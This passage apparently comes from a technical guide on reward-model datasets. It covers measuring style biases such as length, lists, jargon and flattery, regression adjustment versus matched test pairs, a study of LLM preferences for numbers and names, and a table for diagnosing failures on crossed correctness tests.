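With an answer key, any preference for a long wrong answer is a fault. With pairs labelled by taste, the builder needs to know how much people like the feature themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human judgements of 100 test pairs for each of their five style features. For pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most raters preferred that version and 0 otherwise. Their two measures are

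$$\text{skew} = \frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac1N\sum_i \big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\big| .$$

A reward model's skew toward a feature can be a misleading guide to how often it disagrees with people. The reward models strongly favoured lists, but people did too, so they seldom disagreed. The models' skew toward flattery was close to people's, but disagreement was common because models and people favoured flattering responses in different comparisons.

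Having more of a feature correlated, on average across the five features, at +0.36 with the models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. Imbalances in the training data explain some of this gap. When only one response in a training pair used jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. The trained models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon test pairs. Someone checking the data for balance before training would probably have considered that imbalance mild, which is a good reason to test the model as well.

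### Adjusting instead of matching

A builder can also estimate a reward model's preferences by regression, without constructing special test pairs. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. They then fitted

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon,$$

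where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything specific to prompt $i$. With two responses per prompt, subtracting one equation from the other removes $\alpha_i$. The regression then explains the score gap by the pair difference.

One reward model was trained on HH-RLHF and other data, and an earlier one only on the other data. The weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Comparing the two helps show whether the pairs taught a bias or merely failed to remove it. The later model still preferred the rejected response in 26% of pairs. But where both models disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label in only 34% of pairs, so doubtful labels may explain many of these apparent failures.

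Regression can't separate features that always occur together. A standard warning sign is a high variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variance that the other features explain. Revel and colleagues dropped features with a factor above 5. If correct answers are always longer, the factor is infinite, and dropping length attributes its effect to correctness. A builder should therefore run the regression on varied responses rather than on the matched training pairs.

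*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) suggests how well adjustment can work under good conditions. The researchers asked language models which of two numbers or two first names they preferred. They used 200 numbers and 200 names, and presented each pair in both orders under 50 wordings of the question. They then fitted a logistic regression, with the same form as the linear Bradley–Terry model, to the choices, using features such as a number's size and digit sum or a name's popularity.

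They then built minimal pairs, which differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible on the rest. The regression's predictions correlated with the win rates in these pairs at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of 5.1 and 7.8 percentage points.

Unadjusted comparisons could be badly misleading. Multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of them, depending on the model, but won 81% to 85% of comparisons in minimal pairs. Other features that counted against these numbers had probably hidden the preference. Even minimal pairs can't fully isolate this feature, because any number divisible by both 2 and 5 is a multiple of 10, so the other number in the pair can't match on both.

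Statistical adjustment may do nearly as well as matched pairs when the relevant features are known and measured. That is realistic for length or bullet points but less so for tone or quality of explanation, and a full response has far more unlisted features than a three-digit number. An error of 5 to 8 points is small next to a 30-point preference but large next to the 2- or 3-point imbalances that a careful builder worries about. The study measured existing preferences and didn't train a model, so it doesn't show that adjustment could replace matching in a training set.

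### What to change after a failure

The pattern of results usually narrows down which part of the dataset to change. The table uses RM-Bench's levels, with length as the shortcut.

| Result | Likely cause | What to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal is good, Hard is below 50% | Length outweighs correctness | Signed length differences, including those in distant pairs; then add tied pairs |
| Normal is near 50% | The model doesn't detect the errors | Labels of the closest pairs, their weight in training, and the choice of base model |
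| Hard is above Easy | Training has overcorrected | Share of pairs in which the rejected response is longer |
| One type of error has low accuracy | The training edits were too narrow | Range of errors in the pairs |
| Subtle errors rank correctly, crude ones don't | Matching removed the crude errors | Caliper and share of distant pairs |
| Originals usually beat sham edits | The model recognises the reviser | Direction of revision, or revision of both responses |
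| Score gaps survive a change of prompt | The model ignores the question | Tied pairs with unrelated questions |

To find out whether matching itself helped, the builder needs to train a second model on the same number of random pairs from the same pool and evaluate both models on the same crossed test. With 400 questions, chance alone moves an accuracy near 50% by about 2.5 points, so a difference of one or two points means little. This comparison would also test embedding-nearest-neighbour pairing directly.

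The crossed test also works for a language model trained with DPO, using the log-probability ratio from the first section as the score. The calculation has to include the frozen starting model. When Liu and colleagues left it out, the average accuracy of four DPO models fell by 6 to 14 points. But ranking prepared answers doesn't show what the model writes, so the builder should also sample its responses and check whether they have become more correct or only longer.

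The same applies after reinforcement learning with a reward model. Optimisation may produce kinds of answer that the crossed test didn't include, such as a 600-word reply with a table and a wrong arrival time. Adding correct and incorrect versions of these answers to the test shows whether the reward model still scores the correct versions higher.
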